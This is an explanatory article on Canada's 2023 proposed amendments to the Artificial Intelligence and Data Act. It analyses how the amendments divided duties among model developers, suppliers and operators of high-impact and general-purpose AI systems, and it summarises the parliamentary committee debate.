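# Canada's 2023 proposal to divide AI duties among model developers, system suppliers and those running the systems

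## The bill and the problem the amendments were meant to solve

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on how private companies build, supply and run artificial intelligence. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, alongside a rewrite of the country's private-sector privacy law. On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent extensive amendments to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which was studying the bill. The original bill placed most of AIDA's duties on a single class of people "responsible" for an AI system. The amendments would have removed that class and given separate duties to those who supply machine learning models, those who make finished systems available and those who manage the systems' operations. The government called this sequence of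 organisations, from those that build a model to those that run a system day to day, the AI value chain.

Neither Bill C-27 nor the proposed amendments became law. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

### One class of responsible persons

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces AIDA's original wording alongside the new. Under the old section 5(2), a person was responsible for an AI system if they did any one of four things in trade between provinces or countries: "design, develop or make available for use" the system "or manage its operation".

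The responsible person had four main duties. They had to assess whether the system was "high-impact" (section 7). If it was, they had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (section 8), and monitor whether those measures were followed and whether they worked (section 9). They also had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm (section 12). Biased output meant, roughly, an unjustified adverse distinction between people on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

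Suppose one firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants, a second firm sells it and an employer runs it. Under the bill, all three would have been responsible for the tool. Each would have had to establish mitigation measures, monitor them and report material harm, although perhaps only the employer could see which applicants the tool was rejecting. The bill had no rule for dividing these duties among them.

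Section 11 of the bill distinguished suppliers from operators. Whoever made a high-impact system available had to publish a description of its intended use, while whoever managed its operation had to publish a description of its actual use. The drafters were therefore aware of the distinction, but they applied it only to publication.

Organisations developing AI systems did not want to be responsible for what happened after deployment, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the minister's department. In Annex B of the November letter, a guide to the amendments, the department reported that they feared obligations beyond their "operational scope or capabilities", but it named no companies. A commentary on DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, argued more bluntly that the bill's wording would make developers and deployers responsible for the same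 requirements at the same time, which it called unworkable.

Section 30(4) of the bill gave a defence to anyone who had exercised due diligence to prevent an offence, and a developer who could not see a customer's operations could presumably have relied on it. But a defence to prosecution does little to help a firm decide what to test or what to write into a contract. The overlap was also a problem for the public, because three parties with identical duties can each assume that another is doing the monitoring.

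### What the government had already said about roles

The Government of Canada first responded in its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a policy paper that Deeth Williams Wall's *Government of Canada Publishes a Companion Document* (2023) dates to 13 March 2023. The paper set different expectations for different activities. Businesses that designed or developed a high-impact system would identify and address its risks and document its appropriate uses and limits. Businesses that made one available would consider how customers might use it and make sure that users understood the restrictions. Those that managed operations would use the system as indicated, mitigate risk and keep monitoring. A business that only designed or developed a system, and had "no practical ability to monitor the system" afterwards, would have different obligations from the business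 running it, which was very nearly the assurance that developers wanted.

Neither the bill nor the amendments defined what it meant to manage a system's operations. The best guide is the Companion Document, which described this as supervising the system while it is in use, including starting and stopping it, monitoring its output, controlling access to it, and altering its operating parameters in context.

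In a worked example of how the duties would be divided, a university researcher publishes a model, Firm A trains it on its own data and markets the resulting high-impact system, and Firm B uses that system in its business. The researcher would have no duties under AIDA, because publishing the model was not a commercial activity and a model alone was not a complete system. Firm A would have to meet the requirements for developing the system and making it available. Firm B would have to meet the requirements for managing the system's operations, and would be liable for harm the system caused only if it had failed to meet them.

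All this was a forecast of regulations not yet written. Section 5(2) still made Firm A and Firm B responsible in the same terms, and a policy paper could not change that. Developers who wanted the distinction to be legally binding needed an amendment to the bill.

### From a promise to a text

On 26 September 2023, Champagne promised INDU that the bill would distinguish between two roles. The transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, shows the minister accepting the need for "a clearer differentiation of the AI value chain", between a person who develops AI systems and one who "manages and deploys" them in a business. He provided no draft wording. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, asked for the text that day so that witnesses could discuss it, and Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party objected that members had heard ideas but had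 not seen amendments. On 28 September the committee adopted a motion seeking the drafts.

The minister replied on 3 October with an overview, and law firms' summaries of it differed on how many roles it contained. Deeth Williams Wall's *Innovation, Science and Industry Minister Champagne Summarizes Proposed Changes to Bill C-27* (2023) listed four: one for building machine learning models meant for high-impact uses, one for building complete high-impact systems, one for making those systems available and one for managing their operations. A summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, gave the same four. Gowling WLG's *Minister Champagne Provides Details On Proposed Amendments To Canada's Bill C-27* (2023) and Torkin Manes' *Legislative Update* (2023) each gave three, with only one group of developers. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) noted what appeared to be a further group,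 those "placing on the market or putting into service" such systems, whose duties were not yet known. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) judged the outline helpful but inadequate, as it left many of the earlier criticisms without a proper answer.

On 17 October the committee asked for the full wording of the privacy amendments and agreed to wait for AIDA's until its hearings on AIDA began. The letter of 28 November supplied the AIDA text in Annex A. For high-impact systems it has three roles:

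- The model developer is the person who first makes a machine learning model available for incorporation into a high-impact system (section 9).
- The supplier is the person who makes the high-impact system itself available (sections 10 and 10.1).
- The manager of operations is the person who manages the system's operations (section 11).

General-purpose systems have only a supplier and a manager of operations. The text describes each person by what they do and does not use the short names "model developer" and "supplier".

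The amendments dropped the developer of a high-impact system as a role separate from its supplier. The duties to assess, test and document a system before release fell on whoever first made it available, which would often, but not necessarily, be the firm that built it. Design and development no longer triggered a duty by themselves, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained in Annex B that nobody would have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, before a system reached the market. Annex B helps interpret the amendments, but it has no legal effect, as the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed out to the committee.

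### Models, high-impact systems and general-purpose systems

A person's duties under the amendments depended on what they supplied or ran, so the definitions carry much of the weight.

A machine learning model is "a digital representation of patterns identified in data" through automated processing by an algorithm designed to enable the patterns' "recognition or replication". It is a component of an AI system, a technological system that uses a model to make inferences and generate output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Companion Document had treated the open-source release of a model as exempt from the obligations on making systems available. Under section 9, however, a person who supplied a model in the course of trade for use in a high-impact system would have their own duties. Dividing responsibility relieved some developers of work after deployment but brought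 in model suppliers whom the government had earlier described as outside the scheme.

The definition of a high-impact system changed more. The bill as tabled left the criteria to future regulations, yet section 7 required responsible persons to assess their systems against them. The amendments dropped that section and put a list in a schedule to the Act. A system is high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" a class on the list. There are seven:

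1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination.
2. Decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, their type or cost, and who gets priority.
3. The processing of biometric information to identify individuals, except to authenticate someone's identity with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. The moderation of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, and the order in which users see it.
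5. Health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices for humans, which the Food and Drugs Act already covers.
6. The use of AI by a court or administrative body to make a determination about a party before it.
7. Assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

A system is covered if even one of its intended uses falls within a class. The classes are also broad. The second sets no minimum level of importance for the service, so on its face it covers both a mortgage lender's system and a cinema's discount system. The department replied in Annex B that obligations would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation. That left the list as broad as before and relied on regulations to soften its effects. Although the bill did not apply to federal government institutions, the sixth and seventh classes were meant to cover private companies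 that sell or run AI systems for courts and police forces.

A general-purpose system is one built to serve a wide range of fields and purposes, either as it stands or after adaptation, including some its makers did not consider during development. Champagne's example was ChatGPT. A new section 5(2) confirmed that a system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. The department expected many suppliers of general-purpose systems to block high-impact uses, but if a supplier intended its chatbot for screening job applicants, both sets of duties would apply. Cohere, a Canadian language-model company, asked that a system be classed as only one or the other.

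### Reach, regulations and enforcement

Section 5.1 limited these duties to international and interprovincial trade and commerce. The duties applied to models and systems made available in the course of such trade, and to managing the operations of systems used in the course of it. A system that a company built, sold and used wholly within one province would seem to fall outside the scheme. The section replaced the original concept of a "regulated activity", which had covered design, development and the processing of data for those purposes.

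The amendments fixed in statute who owed each duty but still left much of what the duty required to regulations. These would set out what measures a model developer had to take over training data, what a model card (a document describing the model) had to contain, which features for human oversight a supplier had to build in, and how managers of operations had to test their safeguards. They would also set the deadlines for systems already on the market. In the Companion Document, the government had expected the first regulations to take at least two years after the bill passed. Cabinet, acting as the Governor in Council, could add, change or delete classes in the schedule. Before doing so, it had to consider how severe and widespread the adverse impacts might be, the circumstances of the people who might suffer them, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

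Enforcement would have fallen mainly to an AI and Data Commissioner, an official in the minister's department who could demand documents, enter premises, test systems and conduct audits. The minister could still order a company to fix or withdraw a system. According to the text in Austin and colleagues, a company that breached sections 6 to 12 would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenues, whichever was greater, on conviction for the more serious form of the offence, and up to $5 million or 2% on summary conviction. Separate crimes would have carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% for companies and prison terms of up to five years less a day for individuals. These crimes included knowingly or recklessly making available a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did.

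## What each role would have had to do

An invented case illustrates the duties in Annex A. Lab A trains a language model and licenses it to vendor B for screening job applicants. B builds a tool around the model that reads résumés and ranks the applicants. Employer C buys the tool and runs it to fill jobs in several provinces. Recruitment is on the schedule of high-impact uses, so A is the model developer, B is the supplier of a high-impact system and C is the manager of its operations. Sections 9 to 11 would have given them the following duties, and regulations could have added more.

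| | Model developer (A) | Supplier (B) | Manager of operations (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before first offering the model for a high-impact system | Before first making the system available | While the system is running |
| Data | Establish measures on the data used to develop the model | Ensure that those measures exist for any model inside the system | No separate duty |
| Risks | Identify, assess and mitigate biased output | Assess the impacts of intended and foreseeable uses; mitigate harm and biased output | Identify, assess and mitigate harm and biased output in use |
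| Testing | No stated duty | Test the mitigation; ensure that the system is reliable and robust | Test the mitigation |
| Human oversight | No stated duty | Build in the features that regulations require | Ensure that people oversee the system |
| Documents | Give a model card to whoever receives the model | Give an operating manual to whoever manages the system | Publish a plain-language description |
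| After release | No stated duty | No stated duty | Take feedback from users; stop and report after serious harm |
| Records | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Model developers

Section 9 was headed "Developing machine learning model", but it applied only when someone first offered a model for use in a high-impact system. A developer licensing its model to someone else would have had to comply just before doing so, however long it had spent training and testing the model.

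The purpose of the licence also mattered. If A had licensed the same model only for a video game, section 9 would not have applied. It is less clear what would have happened if a lab had published a model for anyone to use and a stranger had then built it into a hiring tool. Section 14 would have let the Commissioner demand a developer's own assessment of whether its model was "intended to be incorporated" into a high-impact system, which suggests that section 9 depended on the developer's intention. On that reading, a lab with no particular use in mind would have had no duties under section 9, even if many hiring tools later relied on its model. A regulator could have argued, however, that a lab that knew about such uses was making the model available for them.

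In *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, Sookman (2023) objected that the amendments regulated machine learning models rather than their use in high-risk applications, and so covered researchers, data scientists and open-source developers. This overstates the reach of section 9, whose duties applied only once someone offered a model for a high-impact use. The objection is stronger for open-source developers. Section 9 did not exempt models released free of charge, and Sookman (2024) argued that obligations of this kind might be impractical for projects with no central organisation.

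Before licensing its model for the hiring tool, A would have had to establish measures covering its training data and the risk of biased output. The bias duty was tied to the intended high-impact system, so A would have had to consider, for example, whether its model gave lower scores to women who had taken maternity leave. A would also have had to prepare a model card and keep records of the data and processes it used.

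Section 9(1)(b) covered biased output but not harm. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) nevertheless listed it in Annex B among the provisions requiring measures against both, and Cassels' *ISED Minister Publishes Letter on Amendments* (2023) repeated the description. A model can be dangerous without being biased, for example if it misreads the symptoms of every emergency patient equally badly. The proposed text gave the developer of such a model no express duty to deal with that danger. The duty would have begun with the supplier of the finished system, unless regulations under section 9(1)(d) imposed it on developers.

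### Suppliers and managers of high-impact systems

B's assessment would have had to cover the tool's intended use and any other reasonably foreseeable use. An employer could foreseeably reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications, or use the tool to choose staff for promotion. B would have had to take measures against the resulting risks and test whether they worked. It would also have had to ensure that the tool was robust, which section 10 defined as continuing to perform reliably "even in adverse or unusual circumstances". For a hiring tool, this might mean handling a translated résumé or an unfamiliar layout.

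The tool's supplier would have had no duty to publish anything about it. The amendments replaced the original bill's public description of intended use with a manual for the operator, the organization running the tool. Only the operator would have published a description, covering how it was using the tool, what output the tool generated and what it was doing about the risks. Applicants would have depended on the operator's website to learn what the supplier had designed the tool to do.

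C also had to let "users", a term the amendments did not define, give feedback on the tool's performance. The term most naturally means C's recruiters, in which case section 11 gave a rejected applicant no right to complain through this channel.

C's heaviest duty was to respond to serious harm. It arose if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that the tool had caused such harm, directly or indirectly, or that the mitigation measures were not effective against the risk of it. C then had to:

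1. assess whether the suspicion was correct;
2. if it was, stop the tool until additional or modified measures were in place;
3. send a report to the Commissioner; and
4. notify the Commissioner when the tool resumed operation.

ISED wrote in Annex B that this covered "near misses", in which only luck or outside intervention prevented serious harm. The text has no separate trigger for a near miss, so one would count only if it showed that the mitigation measures were ineffective.

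In the hiring case, biased output would not by itself have triggered the duty to stop. If C found that the tool consistently ranked disabled applicants too low, section 11(1)(b) would have required it to mitigate the bias, but it would have had to stop and report only if the harm was serious. AIDA's definition of harm included psychological harm and economic loss, so a lost job could qualify. Whether it was serious enough is unclear, and ISED's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm. The government had put employment on the schedule mainly because of discrimination, yet on a narrow reading of "serious harm", C could have kept a discriminatory tool running while it worked on a remedy.

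Regulations might not have quickly settled what "serious harm" meant. The original bill required notice of "material harm" and gave cabinet a specific power to define that term. The marked-up text from Austin and colleagues shows that the amendments would have removed this power without adding one for "serious harm", although cabinet would have kept a general power to make regulations.

### General-purpose systems

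General-purpose systems such as chatbots would have had a parallel set of rules. Section 7 would have applied to whoever first made the system available, section 8 to everyone who made it available, and section 8.2 to whoever managed its operations.

Many of the supplier's duties under section 7 matched B's. The supplier had to assess foreseeable uses, mitigate harm and biased output, test the mitigation and include features for human oversight. Section 7 also required measures on the data used to develop the system. It had no express robustness standard, and it required a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks instead of an operating manual.

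Suppliers of general-purpose systems had two duties that suppliers of high-impact systems did not. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the supplier had to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could identify the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free, publicly available software. ISED chose this standard because watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in the output, was still technically uncertain. The supplier also had to have a qualified third party assess its compliance before releasing the system.

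The supplier of a general writing assistant would have needed a third-party assessment before launch, but the supplier of a facial recognition system for the police would not have needed one unless regulations under section 10(1)(g) required it. The Commissioner could have ordered an independent audit of either supplier, but only with reasonable grounds to believe that the supplier had broken the rules or was likely to.

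Section 7 also went further than the government's voluntary commitments for generative AI. ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023), published two months before the amendments, recommended third-party audits and methods for detecting AI output only for systems available for public use. Section 7 had no such limit, so it would have covered a general-purpose system sold only to businesses.

The manager of a general-purpose system would have had most of the same duties as the manager of a high-impact system, including shutting the system down and reporting the incident after serious harm. Section 8.2 would not have required them to give users a way to send feedback or to publish a description of the system.

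Annex B is unreliable on who had to do what under section 8(1). It says "operators" had to publish the plain-language description on a public website. The section actually put the duty on the person who made the system available, and required a website only if the system was available to the public. Otherwise, the supplier had to give the description to users. A bank running a licensed chatbot would conclude from Annex B that it had to provide the description, but section 8(1) gave that duty to the chatbot's supplier.

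Section 8.2 made the manager of operations responsible for reporting serious incidents. Annex B also lists "reporting serious incidents", wrongly, among the requirements that section 7 imposed before release. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) followed Annex B and told clients that developers would have to report serious incidents as a condition of bringing a general-purpose system to market.

### Duties that cut across the types of system

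Section 6 applied to all AI systems, including those that were neither high-impact nor general-purpose. If someone communicating with a system could foreseeably believe that they were dealing with another person, the manager of operations had to ensure that the system promptly told them that they were not. C would have owed this duty if it had used a chatbot to interview applicants. Consumer products that people could communicate with only through a physical object, such as a talking toy, were exempt if the object or its packaging carried a prominent notice.

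Section 12 would have required suppliers and managers of high-impact and general-purpose systems to maintain a written accountability framework. It had to cover staff responsibilities, reporting lines, policies on risk and data, and staff training. A manager's framework also had to explain how staff should alert the company to serious harm or failing safeguards. The framework could reflect the size of the business and the risks of the system, so a small business could have had simpler procedures than a large one.

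The system supplier and the company running the system would each have had to write a framework and give it to the Commissioner on request. The model developer would not have had to, even if it was by far the largest of the three companies.

### How one role's duties depended on another's

The model developer would have had to give the system supplier the model card, and the supplier would have had to give the operator the manual. Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki (2024), in *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada*, read the provisions on handing over documents (sections 8, 9.1 and 10.1) as applying to people who made a system or model available "not for the first time". The text has no such limit, and their reading would, oddly, have required the supplier to write a manual but not to give it to its own customers. The better reading is that these sections would have applied to everyone who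 made a system or model available, including the first to do so, while a reseller would only have had to pass on the document and do whatever else regulations prescribed for it.

It is not entirely clear what suppliers and operators had to do with the documents they received. ISED expected suppliers to use the model card to meet their section 10 requirements. But section 10 required only that a card existed, and Cassels noted that the amendments did not specifically address what would happen if a card was incorrect or if someone did not follow it. Section 11 did not expressly require operators to follow the supplier's manual.

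C would have had to report serious harm to the Commissioner, but not to B or A. Under the government's voluntary code, by contrast, a manager should report an incident to the developer if the developer might need to intervene, and the developer should track such reports and update the system, according to ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. Without a similar rule in AIDA, B's other customers could have gone on running a faulty tool until B learned of the problem from the Commissioner or through a reporting duty in a contract.

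The amendments also made system suppliers and operators answerable, to different degrees, for steps that someone earlier in the chain had missed. Under section 10(1)(f), a supplier always had to ensure that the data measures, bias measures and model card required by section 9 were in place for any machine learning model inside its system. If the model's developer had complied, the supplier could presumably have relied on the developer's records or a contractual assurance. If not, the supplier had to supply whatever was missing.

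Section 10(1)(f) covered only machine learning models, although an AI system could use a "model" of any kind. Both Fasken and Guilmain et al. pointed out this mismatch. A hiring tool based on hand-written scoring rules might still have been an AI system, in which case B would have had to comply with the rest of section 10 but not paragraph (f).

Section 11(1)(a) required an operator to ensure that the section 10 steps were complete, and to keep the records, only if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had missed a step. Section 8.2(1)(a) set the same condition for managers of general-purpose systems. Annex B omits the condition and describes section 11(1)(a) as requiring operators to ensure that the requirements were met. Under that description, every operator would have had to check its supplier's work, even with no reason to doubt it.

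A missing manual would have given an employer running an AI system grounds for concern. But section 11 did not require the employer to look for other grounds, so one that asked its vendor few questions might have had less to do than one that asked many. Once it had grounds for concern, the employer might have had to ensure that the model developer's training data met the rules, because the steps listed in section 10 include those for the model.

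### Four variations on the hiring tool

**B hosts the tool.** Suppose B runs the tool on its own servers and C's recruiters log in. B is still the supplier, but it is uncertain who manages the tool's operations, a phrase the amendments left undefined. The voluntary code used the phrase in much the same sense as the Companion Document. In that sense, B would do some of the managing, such as controlling access, and C might do some, such as monitoring output. A later guide to the code, ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, treats a firm that uses AI to sort résumés for its own hiring as a manager.

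The code and the guide suggest that B and C would both have been managers, though neither document interprets AIDA. Each would then have owed every duty in section 11, restoring some of the overlap the amendments were meant to remove. If only B had been the manager, C would have had no duties under sections 6 to 12, because the amendments placed none on a business that merely used a system.

**C builds the tool in-house** on a model licensed from A and never offers it to anyone else. A's duties are unchanged. Section 10 does not apply directly, because nobody makes the finished tool available. But C still manages the operations of a high-impact system, and it knows whether anyone has assessed the tool, tested it and written a manual. If any of these steps is missing, C has reasonable grounds to believe so, and section 11(1)(a) requires it to ensure that the step is completed. On this reading,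 C is responsible for B's work as well as its own, although section 11 does not expressly require it to finish B's part before switching the tool on.

Suppose A never offered its model in Canada but licensed it to B in the United States, and B then sold the tool to C. Section 5.1 referred to international trade without expressly requiring a link to Canada. Sookman, like Guilmain and colleagues, expected the test to be a "real and substantial connection" to the country, which Canadian courts already use in privacy cases. A would probably have been outside AIDA, though perhaps not if it had licensed the model with Canadian customers in mind.

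B, the vendor, would have been covered once it sold to C, and section 10(1)(f) would have made it responsible for the steps that A had no duty to take. Annex B states that this was the aim. In practice B would have needed A's help, because it could not easily have established measures for training data it had never seen. A foreign lab could have fallen outside section 9 and still had customers demanding the same documentation.

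C retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, which favoured men. Under section 10.2, a changed system counted as a distinct high-impact system if the change could create different risks of harm or biased output, make the supplier's mitigation measures less effective, or move the intended use into a different class or subclass on the schedule. C's retraining would meet at least one of these conditions.

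ISED said the rule applied to changes "so substantial" that they altered how a system would meet its obligations, and that it placed responsibility on the party in control of the change. The text sets a lower threshold, requiring only that the risks "could" be different, and does not name the responsible party. If C supplied the altered tool to a sister company, C would be the first to make a distinct system available and would owe the section 10 duties directly. If C kept the tool to itself, section 11(1)(a) would put it in much the same position, because it would know that B had never assessed the altered version. If B had made the change in a software update, B would have had to meet the section 10 duties again before releasing it.

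Section 8.1 applied a similar rule to general-purpose systems, but the rule also took effect when a system's plain-language description was no longer accurate. That description had to cover the system's capabilities, so even an improvement to a chatbot could have made it a distinct system and required a new third-party assessment. The amendments had no equivalent rule for models. If a company fine-tuned A's model (trained it further for a particular task) and passed it on to another vendor, it was unclear whether the result was still A's model or a new one with its own first release and section 9 duties.

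## The committee debate over who should carry the duties

After INDU received the minister's text, the debate largely shifted from whether to divide AIDA's duties to how to divide them. Cohere, the Canadian language-model company, wanted its customers to do more of the work. Another witness wanted the law to also cover the people who collect and label data. Several others thought the amendments covered too many harmless systems, whoever had the duties.

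### Whether duties belong with the company that knows the use

Cohere's *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024), dated 1 March, made a detailed case for moving duties "downstream", to the companies that build on a model or put it to use. The argument had four steps:

1. A foundation model (a large model on which other companies build products) ends up in many applications that its developer neither knows about nor controls.
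2. The risks of an application depend on its context, including its purpose and the language and culture of the people using it.
3. The company that chooses the application is therefore usually the one that can foresee the risks.
4. Safety work on the model does not reliably carry over to the finished product.

Cohere concluded that the downstream company should assess the impact of foreseeable uses, mitigate the risks and make AI-generated output identifiable to the public, while the developer should only have to provide "appropriate support". These requests concerned general-purpose systems, for which the amendments had no separate model developer role. For high-impact systems, Cohere asked the committee to limit section 9 to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a term the EU AI Act uses for the most capable models. Lab A, which licensed its model for the hiring tool, would then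 have had duties under section 9 only if its model was in that group.

Cohere cited three studies of bias in language models for the fourth step, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues (2022), and Steed and colleagues (2022). Cohere read them as showing that measuring or reducing bias in a model has no dependable effect on bias in an application. For example, lab A might remove a model's tendency to associate engineering with men, but vendor B's tool might still rank women lower because of the data B used to adapt the model. This is a good reason to test the finished tool but a much weaker reason to excuse the developer, since a precaution that works unreliably may still be worth taking. The studies were also about bias, so they provide little evidence about other dangers, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice.

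ISED answered in Annex B that safeguards were needed at every stage. The best argument for this is that each company can see and change things that the others cannot. An employer knows how its recruiters use a ranking but cannot inspect the model's training data. If a model has a defect that affects a hundred products, its developer can fix it once, whereas under Cohere's proposal a hundred customers might each have to find and work around it. The customers would also have depended on the developer's view of what support was "appropriate".

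Neither a model's provider nor its customer can handle all the labelling of AI output alone. Cohere pointed out that a customer could remove a watermark without the provider knowing. But Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, said that AWS had already released a watermarking tool within its own model, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024). A customer can add a visible notice to the model's output, but only whoever runs the model, often the provider, can embed a signal during generation.

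Cohere's proposal to move duties downstream would also have raised costs for companies that use AI but do not specialise in it. Foster told the committee that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, and urged members to hear from such companies in Canada. Rachel Curran of Meta said at the same hearing that the large technology companies had the resources to meet AIDA's standard, though Cohere, a much smaller developer, was worried about the burden on start-ups.

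Cohere's strongest argument concerned the assessment of particular uses. Under section 7, the supplier of a general-purpose system would have had to consider any reasonably foreseeable use, an almost unlimited task for a chatbot. A narrower rule could have made the developer responsible for defects common to many uses and each customer responsible for assessing its own use. The amendments came closer to this division for high-impact systems than for general-purpose ones.

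### What it means to make a system available

Cohere also complained that the amendments did not define "made available" or "manages the operations", so a company could not be sure which duties it had. It asked for definitions that would fit the obligations in the EU AI Act and other foreign rules.

Cohere interpreted "makes available" in two ways in its brief. In its recommendations, it treated the organisation that makes a system available as a downstream company. In its reasons, it identified the person who "initially makes available" the system as the model developer. Both readings are natural, because a lab that licenses a model and a vendor that sells a chatbot built on it each make something available.

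AWS was happier with the text. On 7 February 2024, Foster called the minister's clarification of the rules for developers and deployers "a positive development". When Conservative member Rick Perkins asked whether AWS had proposed specific amendments, Foster said the company had asked for clearer responsibilities for the two groups and felt this amendment reflected its comments.

But Foster described only two roles: developers, who make general-purpose AI systems or services available, and deployers, who implement them. Vendor B, which builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, would seem to be a deployer in this sense, whereas section 10 made it a supplier, with the longest list of duties in the chain. Foster's testimony shows that a large supplier liked the principle of dividing duties, but it is poor evidence that companies understood the roles the same way.

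The best defence of the drafting is that one company can carry out several of these activities. AWS sells computing infrastructure, its own models, other companies' models (including Cohere's) and finished applications. A single label such as "developer" would have fitted only part of its business, so it made sense to attach each duty to an activity. That approach still needs a clear description of each activity. ISED had already described managing operations in the Companion Document, and the amendments could have put that description into the Act.

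### The work that comes before a model

Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, argued on 7 December 2023 that the proposed chain of duties started too late in the development of AI. Shee was also the incoming co-chair of a working group on the future of work at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that includes Canada. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), Shee said that data collection, annotation and engineering made up 80% of the work done in AI, and that people did this work by hand. Annotation means labelling examples, such as marking which photographs contain a pedestrian, so that a model can learn from them.

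Shee argued that competition drives down these workers' pay and conditions, that careless or exploitative practices also produce biased and low-quality systems, and that buyers have no way of finding out. He cited a *Wired* article about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did training tasks for as little as one cent each. He wanted AIDA to require companies to disclose how they collected and labelled data, what instructions they gave the labellers, whether the labellers were identifiable employees or contractors, and what they had done to rule out child and forced labour. He modelled this requirement on Bill S-211, a recently passed Canadian law on forced and child labour in supply chains. Shee wanted Parliament to pass AIDA with these and other changes.

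Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, told the committee the same day that such work takes a toll on people's mental health, and called for whistle-blower protection. She also mentioned creators whose work AI companies had taken, citing a brief on generative AI by Blair Attard-Frost, another governance researcher. The government's scheme did not include data workers or creators, although both contribute to making a model.

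Shee acknowledged that the amendments covered some steps in the supply chain and required companies to keep records of the data they used. Once regulations spelled them out, section 9's measures on training data could presumably have dealt with poor annotation. The model developer's stated duties could therefore have covered bias that began with a badly instructed labeller, but not the labeller's age or wages, because those duties concerned data and biased output.

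Shee wanted to address working conditions through the information that companies give their Canadian customers, because Canadian labour law does little for a teenager in Pakistan. His proposal did not need a fourth role. A few more lines in the model card would have covered much of it, but the card would have gone only to whoever received the model, and Shee wanted the public to be able to make informed choices.

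### Clam sorters, camping gear and other low-risk systems

Other critics thought the proposal would have imposed duties on too many companies. Sookman was partly right about section 9 when he objected on behalf of researchers and open-source developers. He also objected more broadly that the schedule classed systems as high-impact based on their intended use, regardless of whether they were likely to hurt anyone. He argued that AIDA's definition of harm would not have filtered out trivial cases either, because it set no minimum and might cover even hurt feelings.

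Perkins told the committee about a seafood company in his Nova Scotia riding that used AI to tell surf clams from scallops and to work out which way each one was facing before it went into the shucking machine. He said the software would count as general-purpose if other companies bought it. That is doubtful, because it would still have only one purpose. The underlying image-recognition software might have qualified, and its supplier would then have had to obtain a third-party assessment even if every customer used it to sort shellfish.

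Microsoft's Amanda Craig made a similar mistake when she told the committee that AIDA applied the same rules to software for approving mortgages and software for planning delivery routes. Mortgage approval is on the schedule but route planning is not, and a tool that only planned routes would have been subject to at most the section 6 duty to tell people they were communicating with a machine. When Perkins pressed the point, Craig explained that the concern was the breadth of the general-purpose category, which is a fairer criticism.

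Foster asked whether autocorrect would become high-impact when a police officer used it to fill out a traffic violation, and raised the same doubt about video calls for job interviews. The text partly resolves this, since classification depended on a system's intended uses. An ordinary spelling tool does not become a policing system just because an officer uses it, although a product sold to police for writing reports might be one. Curran's example of a Canadian retailer using an automated system to rank camping gear on its website is harder to dismiss. The schedule included the order in which people see content on online platforms, and it set no minimum for how important that content had to be.

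The government answered that duties would scale with risk. This works for duties such as mitigation, where the retailer would have had little to do, but much less well for duties that cannot be partly performed. The proposal required every supplier of a general-purpose system to get a third-party assessment, and Cohere told the committee that these assessments are expensive and that few experts can carry them out. It wanted to limit the requirement to systems posing a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

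Google and Meta suggested a threshold of material harm. Curran thought this would still cover decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and it would probably have exempted the camping retailer. But somebody would have had to decide which systems met the threshold, and if each company judged its own products, the law would have returned to something like the self-assessment in the original bill. The schedule was crude, but it avoided this problem and made clear in advance who was covered.

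Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether elected legislators might legitimately draw the line in a different place from the industry. Foster agreed that they might, but warned against spending companies' limited resources on unnecessary, complex assessments. Curran preferred the original bill to the amendments because it left most of these questions to regulations while other countries worked out their own positions. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party saw a choice between trusting a somewhat vague bill and trusting the industry without a law, possibly for five years or more.

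### Complaints about the process

In *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting*, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, 11 other organisations and 18 individuals asked INDU on 14 December 2023 to start its AIDA hearings again. They mainly argued that the minister had in effect produced a new bill. The package ran to 38 pages with its explanatory text. More than 40 briefs had been written by people who had not seen it, and the members of Parliament who debated AIDA at second reading had not seen it either.

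The signatories wrote that no witness had yet been able to comment on the proposals, but Shee had done so a week earlier, at a hearing where two signatories, Brandusescu and Bianca Wylie, also testified. In February, the committee questioned AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft about the amendments. Witnesses who had appeared in the autumn were still at a disadvantage, because they had split their few minutes between the privacy law and an AI law whose final form they did not know.

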